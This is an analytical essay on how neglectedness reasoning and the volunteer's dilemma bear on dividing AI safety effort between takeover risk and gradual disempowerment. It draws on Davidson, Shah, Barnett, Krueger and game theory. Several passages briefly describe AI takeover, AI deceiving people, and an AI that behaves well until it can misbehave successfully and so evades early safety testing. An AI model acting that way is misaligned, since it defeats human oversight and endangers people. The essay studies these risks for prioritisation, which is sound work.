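# Neglectedness reasoning and the volunteer's dilemma in allocating AI safety research effort

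## Neglectedness, public goods and the argument at issue

Neglectedness reasoning favours spending limited money or labour on problems that few people are already working on, other things being equal. It spread through effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given effort, and people now use it to choose which risks from artificial intelligence (AI) to study and fund. Many of them give less weight to a risk if they see others working on it, and also if they expect others to notice it later and deal with it.

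Suppose a researcher must choose whether to devote her career to the risk that AI systems suddenly seize control or to the risk of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI systems take over more of the work, and then more of the decisions, on which economies and governments run. She thinks the two are equally likely and equally bad. She chooses to work on takeover because disempowerment would happen in the open, over years, and she expects economists, lawyers and civil servants to take it up once the effects show. A forum post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, makes a similar contrast. It argues that by the time a takeover is apparent it may be too late to respond, and that powerful AIs or people will be pushing to bring it about, whereas disempowerment builds slowly.

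### What neglectedness measures

Neglectedness means how few resources a problem receives, measured as one divided by the total. It is one of three factors whose product gives marginal value, the good done by one more unit of money or labour, given what people already spend. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry, Holden Karnofsky first developed the scheme around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the factors exact definitions in late 2014:

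- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

In the product, "% of the problem solved" cancels, and so does "% increase in resources". What remains is good done per extra person or dollar. Some invented figures for the researcher's choice show how much the last factor can matter:

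| Risk and size of field | Good per 1% solved | % solved per 1% more resources | % more resources per extra researcher | Good per extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, 200 researchers | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Gradual disempowerment, 20 researchers | 10,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Gradual disempowerment, 2,000 researchers | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 50 |

With 20 people in the field, she would do ten times as much good on gradual disempowerment as on takeover. With 2,000 she would do a tenth as much. The risk itself is the same in both rows, so her choice hangs on which headcount she should use. (The table holds tractability fixed as the field grows, which amounts to assuming logarithmic returns: each doubling of effort solves the same further share of the problem.)

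Let V be the value of solving the whole problem, R the resources spent on it, and p(R) the share of the problem those resources solve. Marginal value is V × p′(R), where p′(R) is the extra share solved per extra unit of resources. This equals V × [R × p′(R)] × (1/R). The bracketed term is tractability, the response to a proportional increase in resources, and 1/R is neglectedness. The two Rs cancel, so the split only makes the parts easier to estimate and doesn't change the result.

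People use "neglected" in several senses. According to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, people often take it to mean "no one else is working on it". That post instead defines it as the good that an additional person would do, but this is marginal value, the product of all three factors rather than neglectedness alone. Others mean that a problem gets less than it deserves, but a problem can have very few people working on it and deserve no more. The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives ageing as a possible example in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*: few institutes work on its physical causes, partly because many scientists believe them very hard to address. 80,000 Hours considers low spending a good sign only where others neglect an area for bad reasons, such as placing little value on the people who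 would benefit. Its main example is future generations.

People also do not always multiply the factors as the definitions require. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that the product equals expected value only under idealised definitions, and doubts that these describe typical use. In practice, people assign scores. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness and one with 1,000 gets 6, because every two points represent a factor of ten. Without a comprehensive search, 80,000 Hours staff assume that at least $1 million is going to any problem, since even obscure ones usually attract somebody. This default allows for a small amount of current work they have not found, but they have no general method for estimating future effort, beyond the advice to consider where resources are heading as well as where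 they are today.

### Public goods and the reasons to expect too little

The economics of public goods gives a standard reason to expect a shortage of safety research, and so to limit how much anyone counts on others to supply it. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives the usual two-part test: one person's use leaves no less for others, and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. Streetlights and unpatented scientific ideas meet both conditions. The idea of a steam engine is a public good, though any particular steam engine is not.

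In the same entry's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero. Bob does better by keeping his money whether Sally pays (100 rather than 25) or not (0 rather than −50), and the same is true for Sally. So they get no station, though both would have preferred to split the cost.

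Enjoying the station while leaving its cost to the other person is free riding. The outcome in which neither pays is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing only their own choice. An encyclopedia entry on *Game Theory* adds that in an equilibrium each player chooses well given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. Any other outcome means that somebody chose badly or misread the situation. If each of ten researchers leaves a risk to the other nine, confident that they will take it up, all ten have misread the situation.

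She is not a free rider in the way Bob is, because she would spend her effort on another public good, whereas Bob keeps his money for himself. If Bob cared about Sally's benefit as much as his own, he would pay the 150, because the station is worth 200 to the pair. People with good motives can still fail for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes collective action problems, in which interests conflict, from coordination problems, in which people want compatible things but lack information. Suppose two altruistic researchers face the same two risks and cannot talk, and the best result is for one to work on each. If both follow the same fixed rule, they choose the same risk. A random strategy, in which a player leaves the choice to chance with set odds, does better. If each tosses a coin, they cover both risks half the time, and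 a quarter of the time neither works on gradual disempowerment.

Neither player gains by abandoning the coin flip while the other still uses it, so this is a symmetric equilibrium, meaning that all players follow the same rule and none gains by changing alone. In the volunteer's dilemma, one person's sacrifice benefits the whole group, but each person would rather someone else make it. This game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which each person decides at random whether to volunteer.

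Safety research mostly passes the two-part test. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the knowledge this research produces is hard to use up and hard to keep others from using. A company can restrict a new interpretability technique (a way of reading a model's internal workings) for a time, but the technique ends up influencing practice across the field. The computing power, money and skilled people that the research requires are all scarce, however, so they have to be allocated. A researcher who spends the year on takeover cannot spend it on anything else.

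A company pays for its safety work but collects only part of the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the incentive to do this work is weakest where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Gradual disempowerment closely fits that description. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory research is also probably undersupplied, because its costs come at the start and its results spill over to others. Benchmarks, the shared tests that developers and regulators use to compare models, are one example. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), whoever pays for a good benchmark captures only part of its value, and keeping it informative costs more as models improve, at the same time as valid tests become more important.

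Some safety work is profitable for the company that does it, so safety research is largely, but not entirely, a public good. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may invest too little, because it does not receive full compensation for the surplus its safety work creates. These results are theoretical, but they suggest which safety work researchers can rely on the market to do. Companies have reason to fix faults that lose them customers, but much less reason to study a slow loss of human influence that no customer objects to.

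A public good is underprovided when there is less of it than would be best for the group as a whole, but a good deal of it can still be provided. Blomquist and colleagues note that a powerful state may gain enough from a global public good to supply it whatever others do. The economics gives the researcher a reason to expect too little safety work in total, but she can't tell from it which of her two risks will get too little.

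### The deference argument

Her reasoning is an instance of the deference argument, the argument that a risk deserves less of one's effort because one can expect others to deal with it. Written out, it has five steps:

1. The risk is real.
2. Other people will see it.
3. They will act in time.
4. Their action will suffice.
5. So my effort is worth more elsewhere.

People who disagree about the argument usually agree on step 1. Step 2 depends on how people interpret an ambiguous danger when others are watching it too, since each may take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. People who see a risk may still not act on it, so step 3 raises the questions of how often people would leave the job to others according to game theory, and whether they behave that way in experiments. AI safety has also existed long enough to ask whether the effort people expected has reached it. Step 4 depends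 on how fast the value of extra work falls as others join, and whether new effort adds to the old or displaces it. Step 5 compares two things the same person could do, and the comparison can change if funders and organisations have other ways to get the neglected work done.

The argument needs steps 2, 3 and 4 all to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If the researcher gives each step an 80% chance, provided the ones before it hold, the probability that all three hold is about 51%. In the table, her work on gradual disempowerment is worth 50 if others also work on it and 5,000 if they do not. Its expected value is therefore about 2,470, nearly five times the 500 she would achieve by working on takeover. She can think it more likely than not that others will handle the risk and still expect to do more good by working on it herself. The example favours that conclusion,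 because it assumes that if any step fails, nobody else works on the risk at all.

More often, some people work on the problem but don't solve it, and that case supports the deference argument. If 2,000 researchers work on gradual disempowerment and fail to solve it, one more would still have added little. Step 4 is stronger than the conclusion requires, because others' effort can make the researcher's own effort a poor investment even when theirs isn't enough to solve the problem.

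### Acting now, acting later, and acting if the risk were real

The phrase "others will handle it" can stand for three different claims, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

One can check whether others are acting now by counting staff and money, after deciding whose to count. 80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, by groups consciously working on the problem, from indirect effort, by groups with other aims whose work happens to help. A company that makes its model more reliable because customers demand it is contributing indirect effort. The charity usually counts only direct effort when scoring neglectedness. It accounts for indirect effort under tractability, reasoning that more direct work will achieve less where others have already tried the promising approaches.

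Counting the people who work on a problem now cannot establish that others will work on it later. For a problem with a deadline, the relevant total is all the work people do before they need the solution, so estimating it requires a forecast. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared scenarios in which roughly human-level AI arrives within twenty years with scenarios in which it arrives in the fifty years after that. He collected five guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. By the median guess, the later problem had so far received three times as much work as the sooner one, and would have received ten times as much by the time it fell due. Five guesses are weak evidence of the actual amounts, but they show how much present and eventual totals can differ. Cotton-Barratt concluded that, all else being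 equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early, because many others will be able to work on the late ones.

His version of deference depends more on the passage of time than on anyone's vigilance, which makes it more robust than most. Even so, later work cannot substitute for work today. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the benefit of much of this labour depends heavily on when it happens. One of his reasons is serial depth, meaning that some research has to proceed in sequence, so a large group of researchers who start in the last year cannot make up for ten missed years. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* entry adds that risks which emerge later might be larger, and that building capacity now might increase the total effort eventually devoted to them.

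The claim that others would act if the risk were real challenges step 1 but does not support step 5. Someone who believes it and sees nobody acting should conclude that the risk is not real. That inference is reasonable if the others have investigated the risk themselves, but not if they are drawing the same conclusion from one another's inaction, which is pluralistic ignorance. Combined with the claim about the present, it also means that nothing could change the researcher's mind, because she would take work on gradual disempowerment as evidence that others are handling it and the absence of work as evidence that the risk is not real. To avoid this, she has to decide in advance how much work she would expect to see, and by what date, if her forecast were right.

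## The case for leaving a risk to others

In 2025 Forethought, a research group studying how the world could manage a rapid transition to very capable AI, announced its launch on an online forum. A reader asked whether the group would consider planning how to avoid gradual disempowerment. A member replied that the topic was in scope and that opinions on the team varied, then gave three reasons for personally ranking it below other work. The member thought people would probably foresee the bad scenarios and act to stop them, especially with advanced AI to help. In the likelier scenarios, the outcome might be alien without being particularly bad. Where it would be bad, it seemed especially hard to prevent.

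The exchange followed *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Forethought had discussed at length. The paper argues that people's votes and buying choices could come to matter less, and that people could lose influence over culture too.

The member's reasons concern, in order, future effort by others, importance and tractability. Only the reason about foresight is deference. Modest doubts compound because the factors multiply, so halving all three cuts the value of the work to an eighth.

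The doubts about foresight and steering also reinforce each other. If people generally foresee such dangers and act on them, the scenarios that still end badly will mostly be ones in which many capable people tried and failed, so the problem was probably hard. This holds only if people who foresee a danger also act on it, which another participant in the thread disputed.

### Slow risks can wait

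Tom Davidson, one of Forethought's founders, spent a couple of days on the paper and published rough notes on it, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He contrasts slow and sudden risks by how postponing work affects its value. He argues that people will understand disempowerment much better once it begins, and so respond more effectively, and that they could also use powerful AI to help. He assumes the AI in this scenario is mildly misaligned, meaning it serves human interests imperfectly but does not sabotage attempts to improve it. In a takeover, the AI that people would turn to for help may be the adversary.

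In this example with invented figures, a researcher will spend one period of her career on takeover and another on disempowerment. Work on either risk is worth 100 if she does it now. Postponed work on takeover is worth only 20, because it will often come too late. If she postpones work on disempowerment, there is a 50% chance that people can still change course when she starts, but better evidence and AI help double what she can then achieve, so the work's expected value is still 100.

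| Order of work | Takeover work | Disempowerment work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover first | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Disempowerment first | 20 | 100 | 120 |

Even if AI gave her no help, working on takeover risk first would be worth 150, compared with 120 for working on disempowerment first. Starting with takeover is better whenever delay reduces the value of that work more than it reduces the value of the disempowerment work.

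This calculation does not depend on what other people do. It requires future people to be better informed and better equipped, but not wiser or more public-spirited, and the researcher can do the later work herself. Davidson's timing argument is therefore a stronger reason to postpone a risk than to leave it to others. If the researcher never returns to disempowerment, her plan depends on someone else doing the later work. Ord's point about serial depth also applies here, so the table may understate the loss from starting late.

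Davidson does rely on other people's rationality elsewhere in the notes, arguing that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a very large incentive to stop it. He expects a few dozen people to control the leading states and AI companies. If they had solved alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. Their situation would resemble Bob and Sally's choice about the radio station, except that they would face it repeatedly. Cooperation can survive in a repeated game because anyone who cheats can expect the others to retaliate later. Davidson also expects millions of AI systems to work on alignment while disempowerment unfolds, which would make mild misalignment less likely to last for years.

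His low ranking depends on likelihood as well as timing. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved are about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. The researcher in the running example thinks her two risks are equally likely, so she can use his point about timing but has less reason than he does to rank one risk below the other.

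### Problems that developers fix as they appear

Rohin Shah applies similar reasoning to misaligned AI itself, the risk that Davidson considers urgent. In August 2019 Shah was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed that advanced AI had about a 90% chance of not causing human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists, who give priority to the long-run future, did nothing more. He called the figure extremely rough. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Bergal (2019) described the estimate as unusually high and attributed it largely to Shah's belief that AI would develop gradually and that AI researchers would correct safety problems as they came up.

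Shah imagined the AI safety field vanishing while its past work remained and conscientious AI researchers carried on, so the "others" he was relying on were the people who build AI. He expected AI systems to fail in less serious ways before they failed in fatal ones. He thought a route to extinction would almost certainly involve an AI deceiving people, and he would be surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system trying to do so. As evidence that researchers respond to such failures, he cited the large amount of research that followed when someone noticed that AI systems treated people unfairly. Companies kept deploying those systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because he judged that the benefits outweighed the harm.

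He also thought developers had a selfish reason for care, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Nuclear weapons differ in this respect, because a country can gain by threatening its rival with them. He gave less weight to two other reasons, both more technical. He thought more powerful systems would probably be easier to interpret, because they would come to use concepts similar to those people use. He also doubted that AI would consist of a single fixed objective attached to a general intelligence, as many arguments for the risk assumed.

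Shah's 90% estimate depended heavily on how fast AI improved. If AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he put the chance of doom at around 70%, though he trusted this figure even less than the 90%. The 90% also covered only AI systems that pursue their own goals against people. Shah noted that his arguments did not rule out humans slowly handing the economy over to AI and losing control of the future without any deception. Anyone who cites the 90% as a reason to leave gradual disempowerment to others is therefore applying it to a risk it did not cover.

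Shah now leads work at Google DeepMind on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he spoke for himself, not the company. He still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but had seen no argument that made it the default outcome, and he still expected people to see many of the problems in advance and deal with them. He did not count the good behaviour of current models as much evidence, because they do not yet pose the problems that first worried him, such as reasoning that people cannot follow. He also acknowledged that early failures might not reveal every problem, because an AI that knows when it will be strong enough to misbehave successfully might behave well until then. Safety methods tested on weaker systems would have to keep working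 past that point.

Based on these expectations, his team plans between three months and five years ahead, depending on the topic, and prepares for the problems it expects in that period. If the preparations fall short, the options include slowing down, pausing or going to governments. Shah thinks it would be hubris to claim to have identified every problem that superintelligence will raise, so he would deal with the more distant ones as they arise. That leaves them to his own future team, which is a good deal safer than leaving them to strangers. The team now monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Shah expected this method to remain useful for about four years, and the team was already considering what would replace it.

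Shah also sees little need to prepare now for when AI can do safety research. An AI that speeds up capabilities research should speed up alignment research similarly, as long as the company is willing to devote computing power to it. He is less confident about governance, because it requires different skills and governments may be unwilling to use AI for it even if the AI is good enough. Finding ways to speed up governance was one of two things he said he would consider if he had to change careers. If the remedies for gradual disempowerment lie mostly in law and politics, Shah's reasoning gives the researcher a reason to start on them early, because AI is less likely to speed up that work later than it is to speed up technical research.

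### Whether humanity will be inattentive

Davidson and Shah rely mainly on people close to AI development. Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) extended the argument to governments and the public. He objected that many stories about AI assume an "inattentive humanity" that fails to anticipate the danger or does little about it. In one such story, an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people and drops out of the news as quickly as an oil spill. Barnett agreed with Stefan Schubert's reply that people understand oil spills but would be far more alarmed by harm from a new technology that grows more powerful every year.

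Barnett's evidence was that in 2023, while AI was still fairly harmless, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain called an international summit, Congress held a hearing, and prominent scientists warned publicly of extinction. Barnett also thought the timing suggested that progress in language models had prompted this response, more than any campaign by effective altruists. If so, it would have come without them. However, these events are stronger evidence of attention than of lasting action, since President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

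Barnett predicted that governments would tighten rules as AI systems grew more capable. He based this on these events and on his expectation that AI would improve continuously and noticeably over years. He gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. He therefore advised effective altruists to work less on bringing about regulation and more on making it good. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as a rule that went wrong. It made bypassing digital locks illegal even when no copyright infringement followed, and some people blame it for discouraging research on cryptography.

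Schubert (2016) had already proposed a general reason why people underestimate such responses. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* argues that forecasters often assume others won't act to prevent a disaster, as Marx did when he predicted that ruling classes would fail to avert revolution. Extrapolating a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Forecasters also blur predictions with warnings, so that "this will happen unless we act" turns into "this will happen". One of Schubert's examples is the year 2000 computer bug, where people acted and the disaster did not come. Readers answered with counterexamples, including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis, and one pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of warnings and their outcomes. The examples show that people sometimes act in time, but without such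 a sample we can't tell how often.

Another forum comment applied this reasoning to neglectedness. It argued that nobody now needs to devote a career to the safety of far-future spacecraft, however important spacecraft become, because the people who build them will surely work on it. The commenter thought the case for working on AI risk was much stronger, but expected the field to stop being neglected and argued that this should substantially lower its priority today. Someone objected that countermeasures might come only because effective altruists had pressed for them. The commenter replied that this pressure helped at the margin, but that people would very likely have acted eventually without it.

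Given this objection, the researcher has to forecast how much others will do if she stays away, because the total she expects may include work that she and people like her bring about. She also needs to know which risk the others will take up, and the case's own proponents disagree about that. Davidson would postpone the slow risk and work on the sudden one. Barnett expected governments to address the most conspicuous dangers, including an AI coup, and worried more that nobody would seriously address long-term drift in the values of AI systems.

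### A ranking and the conditions behind it

None of these people concludes that the risks are small enough to ignore. Shah thinks misalignment is plausible enough to justify significant effort, and has spent years working on it. In the discussion below his notes, Davidson agreed that gradual disempowerment would deserve attention while it was happening. Barnett wanted effective altruists to set a higher bar for treating any part of AI risk as needing special attention. Schubert warned that it would be dangerous to let his own argument reduce anyone's efforts, because an optimistic prediction can also defeat itself by leading too many people to leave the work to others.

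Researchers who leave a risk to others are ranking uses of effort, and they can be right to rank a risk last even when it is serious. The ranking can also change as people act on it. If every researcher moved from studying disempowerment to studying takeover, one more person's work on disempowerment would be worth more than before.

For the ranking to be sound, the expected response has to arrive and work. The arguments above depend on four conditions:

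- Warnings are visible before the worst harm.
- The people able to fix the problem have private reasons to do so.
- They have time to respond.
- The early harm is reversible.

People who see what AI does may take the risk more seriously without any outside persuasion. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about their views on safety, and Shah recalled that when it asked what had changed their minds, all but one named some improvement in AI capabilities. But a loss of human influence may be harder to notice than a capable model. When Davidson tried to construct the most plausible version of the disempowerment scenario, he imagined people choosing AI systems that played down the danger and treating those who warned of it as opponents. He found the result more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely.

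People in charge have the strongest selfish reasons to prevent a failure when it would kill them. This supports Shah's argument about extinction but applies much less to gradual disempowerment. In the version Davidson constructed, company leaders and officials do not expect to die, so their selfish reasons to intervene are weak. Even developers who care about safety are limited in what they can do. Shah advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic, because a model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, a change made for one can interfere with meeting others, and staff can make only a few safety improvements at a time.

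Shah expects AI to improve smoothly relative to the computing power and labour that go into it. But if AI starts to supply much of that labour, it could still improve very quickly in calendar time, leaving legislatures little time to act. Wiblin reports in his summary of the interview that Shah expects the first automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient, which would put years between their arrival and a full explosion in capabilities. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects a shorter delay. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, which 80,000 Hours released on its podcast, he argued that capabilities will probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research.

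Reversibility matters because learning from early failures means letting some of them happen. The failure in Shah's fairness example is reversible, since companies could correct a biased system after deploying it. Gradual disempowerment is harder to judge, because part of what people would lose is their ability to respond. Davidson thinks they would keep that ability, because humans would still own most capital when their wages disappeared, states could tax AI systems' earnings, and people with formal power could use it to change course. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect voting and consumer choice to weaken as AI takes over the work. If they are right, the people the researcher is counting on will have less power to fix the problem as it becomes clearer to them.

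## The case against relying on others

David Krueger, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, answered the Forethought member's reasons one by one. He made three objections to the claim that people would probably foresee the danger and stop it. First, he wrote that many people do not see it coming, including the AI safety community, which he thought had been too optimistic about companies putting safety ahead of competitiveness. Second, he argued that foresight would not be enough, because the bad outcomes come from social dilemmas, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Third, he called the reasoning fallacious because it seemed to assume that "if it is a real problem, other people will address it".

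He is right that step 1 of the deference argument does not support steps 2 and 3, because a risk can be real without anyone working on it. But the member made a hedged forecast that relied partly on help from advanced AI. That forecast may be wrong, but it is not a fallacy. To show that it is wrong, a critic has to explain why people who could deal with the risk would fail to do so. Krueger's point about social dilemmas is one such explanation.

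The two were closer on tractability. Krueger took the member to mean that others would not neglect the problem and that nobody could do much about it. Krueger thought that people neglect it now, and that it might take a lot of work to become tractable but is important enough to deserve that work. If he is right, a researcher can find nothing useful to do yet without the field being hopeless.

### Seeing the danger and still not acting

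Bob and Sally can foresee that they will have no radio station and still not pay for one. Voters have a similar reason not to inform themselves. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter who spends weeks studying monetary policy does all the work of making a better decision and gets almost none of the benefit. The economist Bryan Caplan extends this reasoning from votes to beliefs. He argues that people are free to believe whatever feels best if being wrong does not harm them, and he calls this rational irrationality.

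Nothing most people do is likely to change the outcome of AI risk, so their opinion of it will depend on whether that opinion is comfortable, suits their politics or makes them look clever. Someone who owns shares in Nvidia has a small financial reason to dismiss the risk, which is enough to sway them when they have no opposing incentive.

People who build AI may also have too little selfish reason to avoid adding to the risk. Suppose an engineer at an AI company raises the risk of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points by speeding up development. That amounts to about 80,000 deaths in expectation, but if he counts only his own life, he may well decide that the salary is worth it. Five thousand engineers like him would add five percentage points to the risk, and none of them would have a selfish reason to stop. Shah's point that extinction would be as bad for developers as for anyone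 else doesn't answer this, because a selfish engineer weighs his salary only against the risk he can remove by himself.

The argument loses force as control becomes more concentrated. The few dozen leaders Davidson has in mind do have selfish reasons to prevent a disaster, though some might gamble on coming out ahead. The argument is also weaker for altruists, to whom 80,000 lives are a very good reason to change jobs. So the comparison with voters gives the researcher grounds to expect little from the general public, but not to expect that nobody will act. She was counting on economists, lawyers and civil servants, who don't need to be altruists if employers will pay them to study the problem.

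Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments and companies would keep wanting to preserve human control as AI replaces people. They ask whether people would notice the change and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily", because pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. Workers now receive about 60% of American national output as pay. If AI takes over their work, that money goes elsewhere, and people might look to the state to restore their position. But a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one that depends on their labour. The companies that gain from replacing people can also spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to competitors that do not.

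The early stages might also look like success. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, the economy grows quickly and people live well on investments or government payments, but they make fewer and fewer of the decisions about what the economy produces. The researcher planned to leave the problem until its effects showed. If those effects are rising incomes and cheap services, the professionals she is relying on may see nothing to investigate.

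Readers have questioned how this would end with nobody in charge. Companies run by AI would still have shareholders, who would presumably want their profits and would spend them on things people like. If the economy started starving people to build things no human wanted, a politician could win an election by promising to stop it. These readers found it easier to imagine power passing to a small group than to no one, and asked for one plausible story from start to finish. The paper mostly describes mechanisms, so it gives the researcher reasons why others might fail but no good estimate of how likely that is.

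People can escape social dilemmas through laws that bind everyone. They pay taxes for streetlights, for example, because the law requires everyone to pay, so no one gains by holding back. The Forethought member suggested a similar remedy for AI, writing that the more seriously one takes gradual disempowerment, the more valuable it would be to have a single project, perhaps a multilateral one, develop AGI instead of many companies and countries. The member was very unsure about this, but a single project would remove some of the competition that Krueger blames.

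The deference argument can fail at step 3 in a social dilemma, because people may see the risk and still not act. That doesn't by itself give the researcher a reason to work on it. If competition stops everyone else who sees the danger from averting it, it may stop her too. In the invented figures, with only 20 people in the field, her work on gradual disempowerment was ten times as valuable as work on takeover. If the dilemma makes gradual disempowerment twenty times less tractable than those figures assumed, work on takeover is twice as valuable instead. Her work avoids this loss of tractability to the extent that it changes the incentives, for example by designing a tax or a treaty that governments would accept.

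### Passing the problem to the next field

During a year and a half of conversations about gradual disempowerment, one of the paper's authors noticed that people tended to expect problems in one area to be solved by another. When he explained how automation might strip people of economic power, listeners often replied that the state would redistribute the money. When he explained why states might stop responding to their citizens, they said that culture and democratic institutions would prevent it. When he turned to culture, they went back to economic or political solutions. He compared this to a shell game, in which the pea is never under the cup the player picks. He found the habit especially common among people who specialised in one of these areas.

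States regulate economies and culture influences states, so it is reasonable to expect one system to compensate for another. But all three may weaken for the same reason, that they no longer depend on people. Suppose each has an 80% chance of protecting human influence. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If a single cause makes them all fail together, the chance is 20%. Someone who studies only one of the systems can't easily tell which figure is closer to the truth.

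A commenter likened this to the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when others are present. Unlike bystanders at an accident, the specialists are not all looking at the same thing, and each can honestly believe that someone in another field is better qualified to deal with the problem. An economist who leaves redistribution to political scientists properly respects their expertise. The mistake appears only when somebody puts the specialists' answers together and finds that nobody in any field has accepted the job.

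Alignment researchers have their own version of this reasoning, in which they leave the problem to future AI instead of another field. On this view, either aligned AI will solve the problem or everyone is doomed anyway. The paper's author replied that a powerful AI will most likely belong to a company or a government, and that weaker AI will already have changed what those institutions want. An AI that faithfully serves such an institution may not be instructed to restore anyone else's influence. This is a bigger problem for Davidson's case for postponing the work until AI can help than for Shah's, which relies on that help mainly in technical research.

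The author also thought that institutions steered people away from the subject. The founders of the leading AI companies started them because they worried about technical dangers and misuse of power, and much of the safety field's funding and career structure followed those concerns. In early 2025 he guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking gradual disempowerment seriously.

Other people in the discussion offered more mundane explanations for why the idea had been ignored. One had read the paper's executive summary, found the scenario unlikely for a few quick reasons, and stopped there. He expected, for example, that AI would advance faster and power would be more concentrated. He thought most people who ignored the idea disagreed with it. Another said that much big-picture writing about AI is bad and that checking it takes time. He predicted that improving the paper's arguments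 by half would win few new readers, whereas a recommendation from someone prestigious would win many. When a defender said that the introduction took ten minutes and little effort, he answered that he had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still had not found it simple. A third said that he had strongly supported many ideas of this kind but never returned to any of them because he had no time.

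The shell-game account relies on one person's memory of his own conversations, and he had a stake in the idea his listeners were rejecting. The rival explanations are at least as plausible, but they do little to help the deference argument. If people skip the subject because they are busy, their silence is some evidence that they won't take it up soon, but not that the risk is small. Only disagreement from people who had thought about the risk would be evidence against it. That would weaken step 1, but it wouldn't show that anyone will deal with the problem if it is real.

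The researcher can check for a shell game by following the referrals. She can ask the economists she is relying on whether they expect to work on the loss of human influence, and if they name the civil service, she can ask there. The objection fails if she eventually finds a group that says the work is its job and has the staff to do it. If the referrals lead back to the economists, step 3 has no support, however confident each group sounds.

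### If everyone left it to others

If every researcher left gradual disempowerment to others, nobody would work on it. The usual reply is that they won't all leave it, and that a person should respond to what others will actually do. Someone who knows that 2,000 people are working on a risk does little harm by working on something else, whatever would happen if all 2,000 left too.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, supports this reply up to a point. He discusses act-utilitarianism, on which an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences given the circumstances, including what other people do. Critics had tried to refute the view with the example of a lawn. One person crossing the grass saves a little time and does no noticeable harm, so it seems that everybody ought to cross, which would kill the grass. Regan replied that crossing may be right for each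 person if the others stay off, but it doesn't follow that crossing is right when the others are crossing too.

The objection to deference contains the same mistake. Deference is right only if others will deal with the risk. If everyone left, no one would deal with it, so the people who left would have been wrong about what others would do, like the ten researchers who each relied on the other nine.

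Asking "what if everyone did that?" can also rule out too much. In Regan's two-person version, the lawn is worth 10 if nobody crosses it. The first crossing does 3 units of damage and the second destroys what is left, while each person who crosses gains 4. The total is 10 if neither crosses, 11 if one does and 8 if both do. A rule against anything that would be harmful if everyone did it stops both from crossing, although the best result is for exactly one to cross. The same rule would stop any safety researcher from working on gradual disempowerment, because if they all did, nobody would be working on takeover.

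So far the reply wins. But Regan also shows that people can all respond correctly to one another and still get a poor result together. Two people, whom he calls Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The numbers give the total value of each outcome, and both want the total to be as high as possible:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
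| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. If Whiff alone pushed, the total would fall from 6 to 0, so he is right not to push, and so is Poof. Each has done the best he could given what the other did, but together they have achieved 4 units less than they could have.

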